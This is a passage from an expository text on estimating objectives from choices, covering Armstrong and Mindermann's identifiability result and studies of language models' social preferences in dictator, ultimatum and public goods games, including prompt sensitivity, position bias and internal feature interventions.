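Estimation can also reveal a mixture of objectives in a population. In 2007, Alexander Cappelen and colleagues had pairs of students invest money at rates of return set by chance and then propose how to divide the total. Suppose one player invests 200 and earns 800, while the other invests 100 and earns 200. A strict egalitarian considers 500 each fair. A libertarian thinks each player should keep what they earned, 800 and 200. A liberal egalitarian ignores luck and divides the total in proportion to investment, about 667 and 333. If both players invest the same amount at the same rate, all three would split the total evenly.

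Cappelen and colleagues assumed that each student trades off money against one of these ideals, with random errors. The likelihood of a student's proposals is then the average of their likelihoods under each ideal, weighted by how common that ideal is in the population. They estimated that roughly two in five students were strict egalitarians, slightly fewer were liberal egalitarians, and about one in five were libertarians. These shares describe the group. A student who proposed an even split after equal investments could have held any of the three ideals.

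### Objectives and errors together

These estimates all depend on the assumed form of the errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without such an assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function plus a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the agent's biases. The observer knows what the agent would do in every situation and has to infer both parts from that.

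The difficulty is that every reward function fits, given a suitable planner. A dictator who always gives half could be any of the following.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Equal payoffs | picks the best option |
| Unequal payoffs | picks the worst option |
| To perform the act of giving half | picks the best option |
| To avoid giving half | picks the worst option |
| Nothing at all | gives half regardless |

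This problem is deeper than the ambiguities that Amin and Singh studied. They assumed that the agent always acts optimally, so their observer could remove most of those ambiguities by putting it in new environments. But an agent that reliably picks the worst option will do so in new environments too. If someone acts on the dictator's behalf without making assumptions about her errors, then whatever they do, some reward function that fits her behaviour would make their loss at least half the worst possible loss.

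Preferring the simplest explanation does little to help an observer identify the agent's reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward produces the agent's behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The pairs in the last three rows of the table come close to that limit, because each adds only a line or two to such a program. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds two minus signs, so an agent that wants unequal payoffs and chooses badly is about as simple to describe as one that wants equal payoffs and chooses well.

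Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation most people would find reasonable is longer than these odd ones, because it has to specify each bias in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Unlike the result about reversal, this is a conjecture, and they support it mainly with evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational. Both claims also depend on using a reasonable programming language, and nobody has defined "reasonable" precisely. The conjecture has little force for a single dictator game, since "maximize the smaller payoff" is hardly longer than "give half", but the reversed explanation is still just as short.

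Observers therefore need assumptions about what counts as a reasonable objective or a reasonable error. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and no amount of behaviour is enough to derive them. Because people often agree about one another's motives, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must already share some of these assumptions.

The logit rule contains several such assumptions. It requires the precision λ to be positive, which excludes an agent who wants the opposite of what it tends to choose. Behaviour can't contradict this requirement, because a chooser with U = −x and λ = −1 behaves exactly like one with U = x and λ = 1. The rule also defines utility over payoffs, which excludes an agent who values the act of giving half. Finally, it assumes that errors depend only on differences in utility. Behaviour can contradict this assumption, for instance if a chooser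 makes more errors when the stakes are higher.

### The Preference-Behavior Model

One way to weaken the assumption about errors is to allow several kinds and estimate them along with the objective. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, do this for language models playing games of several rounds. Their Preference-Behavior Model scores the final outcome as

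U = [m((1 − s)x + sy) − q|x − y| + nE] / 10

Here x and y are the players' total earnings, and E is an environmental benefit or harm that never turns into money. The material weight m applies to earnings, and s is the share of that weight placed on the other player's earnings. The weight q penalizes the gap between the players' earnings, or rewards it if q is negative, and n is the weight on the environment. Abels and colleagues fix the scale by requiring m, n and the absolute value of q to add up to 1.

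This formula includes several of the earlier candidates. Self-interest is m = 1 with s = 0, and the total-payoff objective is m = 1 with s = 1/2. Maximin is m = 2/3, q = 1/3 and s = 1/2, because the smaller payoff equals half the total minus half the gap. But s can't be negative, so the formula leaves out the competitive player and any Fehr-Schmidt player whose α is larger than her β. If such a Fehr-Schmidt player took part, the fit would represent her envy as something else.

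Five further numbers describe how the agent turns this utility into choices:

- The choice precision λ works as in the logit rule.
- A discount factor gives later rounds less weight.
- With probability ω, the agent looks only one round ahead instead of planning to the end.
- A repetition bias b is added to the log-odds of whatever the agent did in the previous round.
- With probability ε, the agent lapses and picks one of its 11 actions at random.

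Together they give the probability of an action as

P = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)P_full + ωP_one] + ε/11

where P_full and P_one are the logit probabilities under full and one-round planning. Suppose they are 0.5 and 0.1 for contributing 4 tokens, with ω = 0.25 and ε = 0.11. Then P = 0.89 × 0.4 + 0.01, or about 0.37, and a contribution of 4 multiplies the likelihood by that amount.

The extra parameters can change the conclusion about the objective. For example, the selfish chooser with a precision of 1 takes (5, 5) over (6, 1) only 27% of the time in the first round. But if she has a repetition bias of 3, taking (5, 5) once raises her log-odds of taking it again to −1 + 3 = 2. She then repeats it 88% of the time, as often as the Fehr-Schmidt chooser with β = 0.6 takes it. Three choices of (5, 5) in a row therefore favour inequality aversion over self-interest by about 3 to 1, compared with 35 to 1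 without the bias.

Abels and colleagues therefore fit the objective and the errors together. They begin with prior probabilities that treat all combinations of weights as equally plausible but favour precise choices, long planning and few lapses. A sampling algorithm then draws thousands of combinations of weights and error parameters, with probability proportional to each combination's prior probability times its likelihood. If low altruism and short planning explain the choices equally well, the sample includes both, so the estimate of altruism is appropriately uncertain.

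### Three games and 24 instructed profiles

The tests used three language models, Gemma 4 31B from Google, Muse Glimmer 30B from Meta and Qwen 3.8 27B from Alibaba. Each model played for one to five rounds with a scripted partner and received 10 tokens a round. In the public goods game, each contributed token returned part of its value to each player. In the collective-risk dilemma, both players risked losing some or all of the tokens they had kept that round if their joint contributions fell below a threshold. In the common-pool resource dilemma, the players chose how much effort to put into extracting a shared resource, and each unit of effort earned less as total effort rose. The prompt included the partner's rule, which largely removed the problem of not knowing what the model believed its partner would do.

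Before each game, Abels and colleagues gave the model one of 24 profiles written in ordinary language, or no profile in a control condition. One profile, for example, was an instruction to care about its own material well-being and about equality, and another was to care only about the environment. Twenty-three of the profiles each corresponded to particular weights in the formula, and the remaining one was an instruction to care about none of the outcomes. For every combination of model, profile and game, they ran 500 scenarios with different payoffs and partners, and repeated 100 of them ten times to measure how consistent the choices were.

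The estimates broadly followed the instructions, with correlations to the intended weights of 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game and 0.87 in the common-pool dilemma. The estimated share for the partner averaged 0.05 when the profile gave all the material weight to the model's own earnings and 0.93 when it gave all the weight to the partner.

The estimates reflected intermediate weights less clearly. The average estimate was 0.47 for profiles with an intended material weight of 1/3 and 0.48 for those with an intended weight of 1/2. A model told to care only about the environment had an estimated environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma but 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma.

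A miss like this may mean either that the model did not follow the instruction or that the method misestimated the objective of a model that did. Simulated agents with programmed weights can separate these causes, because their true objectives are known. Stanley and colleagues ran such a check on their own method with 945 simulated pairs of players. The method estimated how altruistic each simulated observer initially expected others to be, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.755 with the true values. That is accurate enough to rank agents roughly, but not to reliably distinguish a weight of 1/3 from one of 1/2.

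### Generous in tests, selfish in games

Abels and colleagues also gave the models 15 sets of standard choice tasks, including several menus that economists and psychologists use to measure social preferences. In the control condition, all three models appeared to value the other player's money about as much as their own in these tasks, but the estimated share for the other player was close to zero in all three games. The environmental weight was also lower in the games, and the weight on inequality was near zero in both settings.

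The difference has large consequences in a public goods game. If a contributed token returns 0.6 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner, the model loses 0.4 and the partner gains 0.8 for each token the model contributes. If we ignore the environment and the gap, contributing is worthwhile when s is above 1/3. A model with the value of s from the tests should therefore contribute everything, and one with the value from the games should contribute nothing.

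Difficulty in planning ahead can't explain the gap. Abels and colleagues used the weights from the tests to predict choices in the final round, when there is nothing left to plan, and the models still earned more for themselves than predicted. Part of the explanation may be that the models were given their partner's exact rule and so treated the partner as a program whose earnings benefit nobody, much as people contribute less to computers than to other people. Describing the partner as a person with a fixed strategy would test this.

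Despite the gap, the tests do measure something. When the models had instructions, the tests distinguished selfish profiles from altruistic ones about as well as the games did, with average estimates of 0.01 and 0.96. The test results failed to carry over to the games when the models had no instructions, which is the case that matters most for learning a model's own objective.

Even with almost no weight on the partner's payoff, the models often left their partners with substantial earnings in two of the games. In the collective-risk dilemma, suppose the threshold is 10 tokens, the partner contributes 5, and players who fall short have a 90% chance of losing everything they kept that round. A selfish player who contributes nothing keeps 1 token on average. If she contributes 5, she and her partner are each guaranteed to keep 5.

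Something similar happens in the common-pool dilemma. In one version, a player who puts in effort x when total effort is z earns 10 + 0.2x(12 − z). If the partner puts in 2, a selfish player does best with 5, which earns her 15 and the partner 12. Putting in the maximum of 10 would leave each of them with 10. She holds back only to avoid the crowding that would reduce her own earnings, but this also raises her partner's earnings and leaves a larger stock for the future. An observer who judged the models by their partners' earnings would have concluded that they cared about others, which their choices in the public goods game contradict.

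### Predicting choices the fit has not seen

A model with nine parameters will usually fit past choices better than one with fewer, even if the extra parameters are meaningless. To guard against this, Abels and colleagues divided the scenarios of each game into four parts, fitted the model to three and predicted the choices in the fourth. They kept all repetitions of a scenario in the same part, so the model was never tested on a scenario it had been fitted to.

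The joint fit predicted held-out choices better than versions that kept the instructed weights and re-estimated only the errors. This suggests the departures from the instructions were partly systematic, since random misestimates would have worsened the predictions. The joint fit also did better on most measures than a version that estimated the weights but assumed almost perfect planning and choice.

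Predicting choices in a different game is a harder test. Abels and colleagues took the weights and error parameters fitted in one game and used them in another without refitting. They compared these predictions with those of an ideal player that followed the instructed weights almost perfectly. In most cases, the transferred fit predicted the model's actual choice at least as often as the ideal player did. It did slightly worse for Qwen when the new game was the common-pool dilemma, and for Muse when the fit came from that game and the new one was the public goods game. Fits from the collective-risk dilemma transferred best, perhaps because that game shares features with both of the others.

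The transferred fit also gave the observed choices a higher probability in every comparison, but this was easy to achieve because the −ln(p) score heavily penalizes confident errors. A forecast that gives the actual choice a probability of 0.3 incurs a penalty of 1.2 points, while one that gives it a probability of 0.0001 incurs 9.2. A forecast of nearly perfect play incurs the larger penalty every time the real model deviates. Accuracy and a score that gives partial credit for near misses are fairer comparisons, and the transferred fit also did better every time on the partial-credit score.

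These results count against some explanations, such as a habit of choosing high numbers. That habit would transfer badly between the public goods game and the common-pool dilemma, because a high number gives money to the partner in the first and takes more of the shared resource in the second. The fit must reflect something about how the models respond to outcomes or to the structure of the games.

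Accurate predictions in a new game don't show that the objective accounts for the accuracy, because the error parameters were carried over too. An experimenter could carry over only the weights and re-estimate the error parameters in the new game, then do the reverse. If most of the accuracy remains when only the weights are carried over, the case for a stable objective is much stronger.

Some evidence suggests that estimated weights carry over between games. When Abels and colleagues estimated the weights separately in each game, the estimates from one game generally matched those from another about as well as the instructions did, or better. But the same formula produced both sets of estimates, so if it misrepresents a motive in the same way in both games, the estimates will agree and still be wrong.

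The average transfer scores also cover only the 23 profiles with intended weights, so they show that a model can follow an instruction across games but provide little evidence of what it would pursue without one. Partners who adapt, or whose strategy the model has to guess, would add errors in its beliefs, which could look like preferences in the fit.

Abels and colleagues acknowledge that fitting preferences and errors jointly does not give a unique way to separate them. Testing the fit on new games can't separate them either, because if we reverse every weight in a successful fit and model the agent as choosing badly where it had chosen well, the new version will predict the same choices in every game.

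## Checking whether a language model's choices are stable enough to interpret

The language models that Abels and colleagues tested looked generous in short choice tasks and selfish in longer games. The models may have had different objectives in the two settings, or their choices may have depended on details unrelated to the payoffs. An experimenter can test the second explanation by changing only how the prompt presents the decision. A model that prefers (5, 5) to (7, 3) should still prefer it when the prompt reverses the order of the options, quotes the payoffs in cents or is in French.

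### What should stay the same

To run this invariance test, the experimenter presents each version of the menu many times and compares how often the model picks each option. Language models usually sample their answers at random, so small differences will appear by chance. If the model picks an option about half the time, then with 100 runs per version, the rates for two versions have to differ by about 14 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

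Raising the amount from $10 to $1,000 changes the decision problem, unlike rewriting $10 as 1,000 cents, and people tend to give away a smaller share of larger sums. But most of the candidate objectives predict no change in the share given away. Multiplying every payoff by k multiplies each allocation's score by k under self-interest, total payoff, maximin and Fehr and Schmidt's formula, and by k² under the product, so the ranking of allocations stays the same.

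Random errors complicate this prediction. Under the logit rule, multiplying every payoff by 10 has the same effect as multiplying the choice precision by 10. A Fehr-Schmidt chooser with β = 0.6 and a precision of 1 takes (5, 5) over (6, 1) 88% of the time, but would take (0.5, 0.5) over (0.6, 0.1) only 55% of the time. A noisy agent can therefore react to scale even if its objective is stable. However, rescaling can't change which option it usually chooses, because smaller payoffs only move its choice probabilities towards 50%.

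Passing the test isn't enough to identify an objective. A model that always picks the first option on the list will pass every version of the test except the one that reorders the options, and a model that follows the rule "give half" may pass every version.

### Ten payoff scales

Han and colleagues used a repeated prisoner's dilemma designed as an invariance test. When both players made the same move, they received the same payoff. The researchers multiplied the game's four penalties (0, 2, 6 and 10) by ten different numbers, from 0.01 to 1,000. Five models played in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. Each agent had a one-line persona, "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", and didn't know its partner's. Ten repetitions of every combination produced 10,000 pairs and 200,000 decisions.

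Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change any preference or best reply, so standard theory predicts no effect. Han and colleagues point out that this prediction holds for a model only if the stated penalties make up its entire utility and their numerical form doesn't affect its choices. The prompt also described a criminal interrogation, and both that story and the persona stayed the same as the penalties grew.

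Suppose an agent values acting out a cooperative persona as much as avoiding 3 penalty points. If its partner cooperates, defecting saves it only 2 points at the original scale, so it cooperates. If all penalties are multiplied by ten, defecting saves it 20 points, so it defects. Predicting zero change in this agent's choices would therefore be wrong, even though its objective stays the same.

The table shows each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales. It also shows the persona effect, which is the cooperation rate with the cooperative persona minus the rate with the selfish one, in percentage points.

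| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Persona effect, two smallest scales | Persona effect, other eight scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

Noise alone would produce a gap between the highest and lowest of ten averages, so a gap is not enough to show that scale matters. To estimate how large a gap to expect by chance, Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels among the pairs 2,000 times. For four of the models, no shuffle gave a gap as large as the observed one, and for Claude only a few did. They also repeated Gemini's games at four of the scales. Its cooperation rate changed by at most 3.8 points between runs, compared with 19 points across scales.

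As the penalties grew, Grok and GPT cooperated more, while Qwen cooperated slightly less. The average cooperation rate across all five models changed by only 15 points, less than the rates of three of the individual models.

Grok mostly defected at the smallest scales and mostly cooperated at ordinary ones. Noise alone can't explain this reversal in a single choice, but a stable preference plus a fixed bias could explain part of it. Suppose the log-odds of cooperating are −1 + 3k, where k is the scale. The agent then cooperates 27% of the time at k = 0.01 and 88% of the time at k = 1. The −1 could reflect a habit of answering "Option A", which was the defecting move. Swapping the labels would test this.

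The effect of scale also varied between languages by a factor of about two within each model, and was largest in English for four of the five models. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts described the numbers as penalties and then asked the model to maximize a reward. Comparing languages therefore also means comparing different instructions, although comparisons between scales within a language are still valid.

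### Personas that worked backwards

At the two smallest scales, where no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish. At the larger scales, Claude and Gemini followed their personas, GPT's persona had little effect, and Qwen and Grok still did the opposite of what their personas implied.

Placing a fixed value on acting out the persona can't explain this, because an agent that did so would follow its persona most closely when the penalties were small. The explanation could simply be that the model treats the penalties as rewards. The same numbers then form another prisoner's dilemma, with the selfish and cooperative moves swapped. A selfish agent picks Option B, because it gets 10 instead of 6 if the other player picks Option A, and 2 instead of 0 if the other player picks Option B. A cooperative agent picks Option A, because each player gets 6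 if they both pick it, but only 2 if they both pick Option B.

Han and colleagues counted Option B as cooperation, so a model that misread the game and followed its persona would appear to do the opposite of what the persona called for. Qwen's effect was 91 points, close to the 100 points expected from a model that always misread the game and always followed its persona. But misreading would explain the whole pattern only if it affected Claude, GPT and Gemini mainly when the penalties were small decimals.

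Han and colleagues do not establish what caused the reversal. They checked that their software scored the moves correctly, but not whether the models understood the dilemma. An experimenter could test whether the models misunderstood it by restating the penalties as earnings, or by asking each model which outcome is best for it. The number of decimal places seems to matter little, at least for Gemini. Writing the penalties with three decimals instead of two changed its cooperation rate by about 1 point, while raising the scale from 0.1 to 1 changed it by nearly 10.

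### How models divide money

Much of the research on how language models play allocation games goes back to a 2023 paper by the economist John Horton, who proposed using the models as simulated people. His first draft used versions of GPT-3 that have since been retired. The current revision, *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026), repeats Charness and Rabin's dictator games with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek. Each model played each game 100 times.

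When not told what to value, the models chose quite differently from the people in the original experiment. Llama's choices looked more selfish, while the other three models tended to choose the larger total. Each model was fairly consistent across its own runs. The mismatch with human choices is a defect for Horton and colleagues, who want to predict people, but someone studying the models' own objectives would use these uninstructed choices as the main evidence.

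Newer models have replaced all four, as well as the eight tested in *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025). That study used the plain dictator game and tested how much its results depended on the prompt. It worded the request in ten neutral ways, with ten runs of each, and separately tried eight amounts, eight units and eight system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message).

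Most of the models usually split the money evenly. When they didn't, they more often gave away more than half, although Qwen tended to keep more. DeepSeek and Claude stayed close to an even split. Gemini varied much more, and it was far more generous when the prompt wrote the unit as "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin". No objective defined over payoffs can explain that difference, since both names refer to the same currency. Gemini also gave away a larger share of larger amounts, the opposite of what people tend to do.

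Short system prompts such as "You are an assistant" had little effect on most models. A long one written for DeepSeek's own chatbot made DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Llama more generous, and one written for Grok did the same to the last three. (The paper is inconsistent about Llama, which it also lists among the models that hardly changed.)

The even splits don't contradict the preference for larger totals that Horton and colleagues found, because every division of $10 has the same total. Llama's choices are harder to explain, because the same 70-billion-parameter version often gave away most of the money in the plain game but looked selfish in Charness and Rabin's games. A fixed weight on the other player's payoff would have to be above 1 to explain the large gifts and close to 0 to explain the selfish choices.

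### Estimates from an ultimatum game

In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) estimated Fehr and Schmidt's two penalties for Gemma-7B, a small Google model. The model played the ultimatum game 100 times for each of several sums between $2 and $10. They estimated α, the penalty for being behind, at 0.454 and β, the penalty for being ahead, at 0.542. They give typical human values as 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β, and conclude that the model puts more weight on avoiding an advantage than on avoiding a disadvantage.

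The estimate of α, 0.454, doesn't fit the model's behaviour. Corazzini and colleagues report that the model accepted any positive offer. Accepting $1 out of $10 leaves a responder $8 behind the proposer, so a responder with α = 0.454 would value the offer at 1 − 0.454 × 8 = −2.6 and refuse it. Accepting it implies an α of at most 1/8.

The estimate of β comes from the model's average offer, but the model may have offered that much only because it predicted that the responder would refuse a smaller offer. That prediction would have been wrong if the responder was another copy of Gemma, but the model may not have been able to predict how a copy of itself would respond. Running the same prompts without the responder's veto would show whether the model still offered as much.

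Corazzini and colleagues also tested whether the model's offers changed when they gave the players male or female identities. Average offers stayed between 46% and 48% whichever identities the proposer and responder had, so the offers were stable on this test, whatever motivated them.

### The order of the options

A model that favors one position in a list of options can appear to prefer the allocation listed there. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured this bias in twelve models by having them choose between two investment portfolios. Each prompt gave the expected return and risk of both portfolios, and the model answered with a single letter.

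When both letters referred to the same portfolio, a model with no bias would have picked each letter half the time. GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4 31B almost always settled on one letter. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to an even split, at about 58 to 42. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others also changed the odds of choosing one of those two over the other. These odds typically changed about fifteenfold in Gemma 4 and by about 17% in Llama 3.1 8B.

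The models' rankings were much more stable. All twelve always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and they seldom chose A over B, B over C and then C over A. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not, which matters mainly when two options are almost equally good.

In allocation games, a bias towards the first option listed can easily mislead an analyst. A model that maximises the total payoff is indifferent between (5, 5) and (7, 3). If it also favours the first option, and the experimenter always lists (5, 5) first, its choices will suggest a preference for equality.

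Buchanan and Foster correct for position by presenting each menu in both orders. Suppose a model's log-odds of answering "A" are 3 when A is (5, 5) and B is (6, 1), and −1 when the two allocations are swapped. Half the difference, 2, is the strength of its preference for (5, 5), and half the sum, 1, is its bias towards "A". The correction works if the bias is the same in both orders.

Buchanan and Foster also tested whether their method could recover an objective they had chosen themselves. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to score portfolios, each with its own fixed penalty for risk, then estimated the penalties from the copies' answers on menus they hadn't seen in training. They estimated a penalty of 0.0045 as 0.00456, and one of 0.0001 as 0.000087. They say that both true values lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but both are just outside the intervals calculated from their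 reported standard errors. The estimates are still close enough to show that a language model can have a measurable objective, at least when it has been trained to have one and answers without reasoning first.

### Have the models seen these games before?

A language model's training text includes many descriptions of economic experiments, so the model may recognize a dictator game and repeat an answer it has read. The models in Horton and colleagues' experiment don't seem to have simply repeated published results. Charness and Rabin's paper was almost certainly in their training data, yet their choices were quite different from those of its participants. They could still have learned from commentary on such experiments that an even split is the respectable answer.

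Experimenters can test whether a model's answer depends on familiarity with a problem by rewording the problem or inventing a new one. Horton and colleagues reworded a survey question about whether a shop may raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They had GPT-4 answer as people with different political views, then translated the question into ten languages, replaced the shovels with other goods, and asked GPT-4 to write versions that would produce different answers. Agents with left-wing personas still generally judged price rises less fair than agents with right-wing personas did, although a few differences shrank or reversed in translation. The effect of the personas therefore didn't depend on one familiar example, but we can't infer from this what GPT-4 would choose without a persona or in an allocation game.

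In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) generated 883,320 new games by varying the rules of a game in which players request money and can win a bonus by asking for slightly less than their opponent. They had 4,500 people play 1,500 of these games. In the average game, GPT-4o agents given instructions based on a theory of strategic reasoning assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's choices as GPT-4o did without those instructions.

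Manning and Horton aimed to predict people's behaviour, but the same technique could test a model's own objective. An experimenter could generate thousands of menus with unfamiliar payoffs and stories, fit an objective to the model's choices on half of them, and use it to predict the rest. Memorized answers would be of little use because the menus would be new. Manning and Horton point out that an agent told to offer between $6 and $9 can match human behaviour in a $20 dictator game, but the instruction makes no sense when there is only $5 to divide.

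### Helpfulness, roles and imaginary money

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. The model may therefore give half because raters approve of that answer. Dropping the word "helpful" from the system prompt made little difference to most of Einwiller and colleagues' models, but changing the prompt doesn't undo the training. A better test, which Han and colleagues suggest for their own results, is to compare the model before and after this further training. If it gives half only afterward, the training is probably responsible.

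The earlier version may also be worse at following the rules of a game. An experimenter can test for this by telling the model which objective to pursue. Horton and colleagues told their models to care only about fairness, only about the total or only about their own payoff, and the models nearly always chose accordingly. The main exception was a choice between (200, 800) and (0, 0), where Llama and DeepSeek would not leave both players with nothing for the sake of fairness. A model that passes this test understands the options, so confusion is unlikely to explain its uninstructed choices. If it fails, as several of Han and colleagues' models did with their personas, the experimenter should check whether the model misread the task before estimating anything from its choices.

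The prompt may also imply a role. One of Einwiller and colleagues' example prompts tells the model to assume it has some money and decide how to distribute it "between you and a participant". The model could answer as a player, or as an assistant suggesting a fair division to the user. An experimenter can vary whether the prompt describes the model as a player, an adviser to one player or a neutral judge, while keeping the payoffs the same. If the model gives half as a judge and little as a player, the even splits in the original version may have been advice. The effects of the long system prompts suggest that this kind of context matters, but those prompts differed in too many ways to show which part was responsible.

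Finally, the model doesn't receive the money. A dictator who keeps $10 can spend it, but a model gains nothing by keeping it. Even with people, Forsythe and colleagues' ultimatum results did not replicate when the money was imaginary. An experimenter can make the allocation matter, for example by letting the model's share pay for searches it needs to finish a task, and compare its choices with those in an otherwise identical game where searches are free. A model that gives half only when searches are free has shown little willingness to sacrifice anything for equality.

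Models could also have learned from human writing to treat larger sums as more important. Han and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results unless the models learned a distorted version of how people respond to stakes. In human experiments, raising real stakes usually has modest effects, and these tend to go in the same direction for a given game. The models' choices shifted in different directions, and much of the change happened among penalties too small for a person to care about.

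### No objective, or one that depends on the prompt

This instability could mean that there is no objective to find. If spelling out "Bitcoin" changes how much Gemini gives away, its gifts can't depend only on the payoffs. Any weights an analyst fits to those gifts would then describe Gemini's giving under one prompt, and might not help predict its giving under another.

The other conclusion is that the model has an objective that the prompt partly sets. Horton and colleagues' models followed very different objectives when told to, and Abels and colleagues found that weights fitted with the Preference-Behavior Model under a given instruction predicted choices in scenarios not used in the fitting. People respond to context too. In Human and Capraro's experiment, labelling an option "Fair" raised the share of participants who chose it by about 22 percentage points, but few would conclude from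 this that the participants had no objective.

An experimenter can distinguish between the two conclusions by keeping the prompt the same and changing the menu. Suppose she tries three prompts, each with 40 menus in both orders, and fits separate weights for each prompt using half of the menus. If each set of weights predicts the model's choices on the other half well, and better than simple rules such as "pick the first option" or "give half", the model behaves as if it has an objective under each prompt. If the predictions fail even under the same prompt, there may be no stable objective to estimate, or the formula may be wrong.

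The idea that a model's objective depends on the prompt is useful only if the analyst can say in advance which prompt changes should affect the objective. Otherwise, every wording could have its own objective, and no result could count against the idea. It's reasonable for the objective's weights to change when the prompt includes "You only care about your own payoff", but not when it uses "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin".

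The analyst can instead report how much the estimates vary across neutral wordings. If β ranges from 0.3 to 0.4, the model would keep everything in the plain $10 game under every wording, but give up $1 to turn (6, 1) into (5, 5). If β ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, the analyst can still predict the second choice but not the first. No single wording reveals the model's preferences free of influence, because even an empty system prompt is followed by a description of the game.

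## Intervening on the process that produces the choice

A maximin dictator and a Fehr-Schmidt dictator with β = 0.6 both prefer (5, 5) to either (6, 1) or (9, 1), so if neither makes mistakes, their choices will always match when (5, 5) is paired with one of these alternatives. But the Fehr-Schmidt dictator values (5, 5) only 0.8 more than (9, 1), compared with 2 more than (6, 1), while the maximin dictator values it 4 more than either. People tend to take longer when two options are close in value, so only the Fehr-Schmidt dictator should be slower when the alternative is (9, 1) than when it is (6, 1).

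### Time, gaze and brain activity in people

Response times carry information about preferences. In *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, all 16 dictators took longer to choose when the options were closer in value. The researchers estimated each dictator's preferred split from response times alone, and these estimates ranked the dictators much as estimates from choices did, with a correlation of 0.83. The estimates show which split each dictator liked best, but not why.

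Researchers have also used speed to argue about whether generosity is instinctive. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* describes one theory that predicts sharing is slow, because people must look at and weigh the other player's payoffs, and another that predicts it is quick, because it is instinctive. In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) found that neither generous nor selfish choices were systematically faster once they accounted for how strongly people preferred one option. They could make a difference in speed appear or disappear by changing the options. Myrseth and Wollbrant (2016) make a related objection in a commentary on *Fairness is intuitive*, in which Cappelen and colleagues treat quick fair choices as a sign of intuition. They point out that even if intuitive decisions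 are fast, a decision can be fast for other reasons.

Eye tracking shows what information a person could have used. Someone who never looks at the other player's payoff can't be trying to match it. In *Manipulating attention facilitates cooperation*, participants who looked longer at the other player's payoffs cooperated more, and those who concentrated on their own cooperated less. *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice* reports that people who put more weight on others' outcomes were less drawn to their own payoffs early in a decision, especially under time pressure. The tracking itself may not distort behaviour much, since *Does eye-tracking have an effect on economic behavior?* found no significant effect on dictators' gifts. However, looking at the other player's payoff doesn't distinguish altruistic, inequality-averse and competitive players, because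 they all need to know it.

Brain imaging has the same problem. *The bright and dark sides of egoism* reanalysed data from 31 people and found different brain activity when they helped out of empathy alone and when they also had a monetary incentive. The temporoparietal junction was more active with the incentive. Researchers associate this region with understanding other people's minds and with overcoming selfish impulses, and *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism*, which covers 32 brain-scanning studies, links it to taking another person's perspective. An analyst can't determine from activity there which of these is happening.

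To connect brain activity to a motive, researchers first need choices that separate that motive from others. *Stable distribution of reciprocity motives in a population* describes a trust game that does this. The investor believes that the experimenter will multiply whatever he sends by 4. If he sends all $10, a trustee who returns $20 of the $40 may want equal payoffs or may want to avoid letting him down. On some trials the multiplier is really 6, and only the trustee knows. Equal payoffs then require her to return $30 of the $60, but the investor still expects $20. About 40% of trustees mainly returned half, 10% mainly returned what the investor expected, and 40% switched between the two motives to their own advantage.

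### Features inside a language model

Researchers can change part of a language model's internal state in the middle of a decision and run the same prompt again, which they can't do with a person. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. They told the model that it was a decision maker paired with another player, and asked how much of $100 it would give. The answer had to be a single whole number, with no reasoning. They calculated the average gift from the probabilities the model assigned to its most likely answers.

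Without a persona, the model gave 46.4% on average. It gave 49.1% when the prompt called it "a generous decision maker" and 22.1% when the prompt called it "a selfish decision maker". The two persona prompts differed by only one word, so that word must account for the 27-point gap. Most of the gap comes from "selfish", which lowered the average by about 24 points, while "generous" raised it by about 3.

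The next step was to find out what the word changed inside the model. The model processes text in 32 layers, and its state at each layer is a list of thousands of numbers. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because each one helps to represent many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite the list as a sum,

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where h is the state, each d is a fixed direction called a feature, and each f is how active that feature is. Zhang and colleagues' autoencoders have 64 times as many features as the state has numbers, but only a few are active at once. This often makes a feature easier to interpret than a single number. One might be active mainly when the text is about dividing something in half, for example. The list of features may still be incomplete, as *Steering LLMs?* (2026) cautions.

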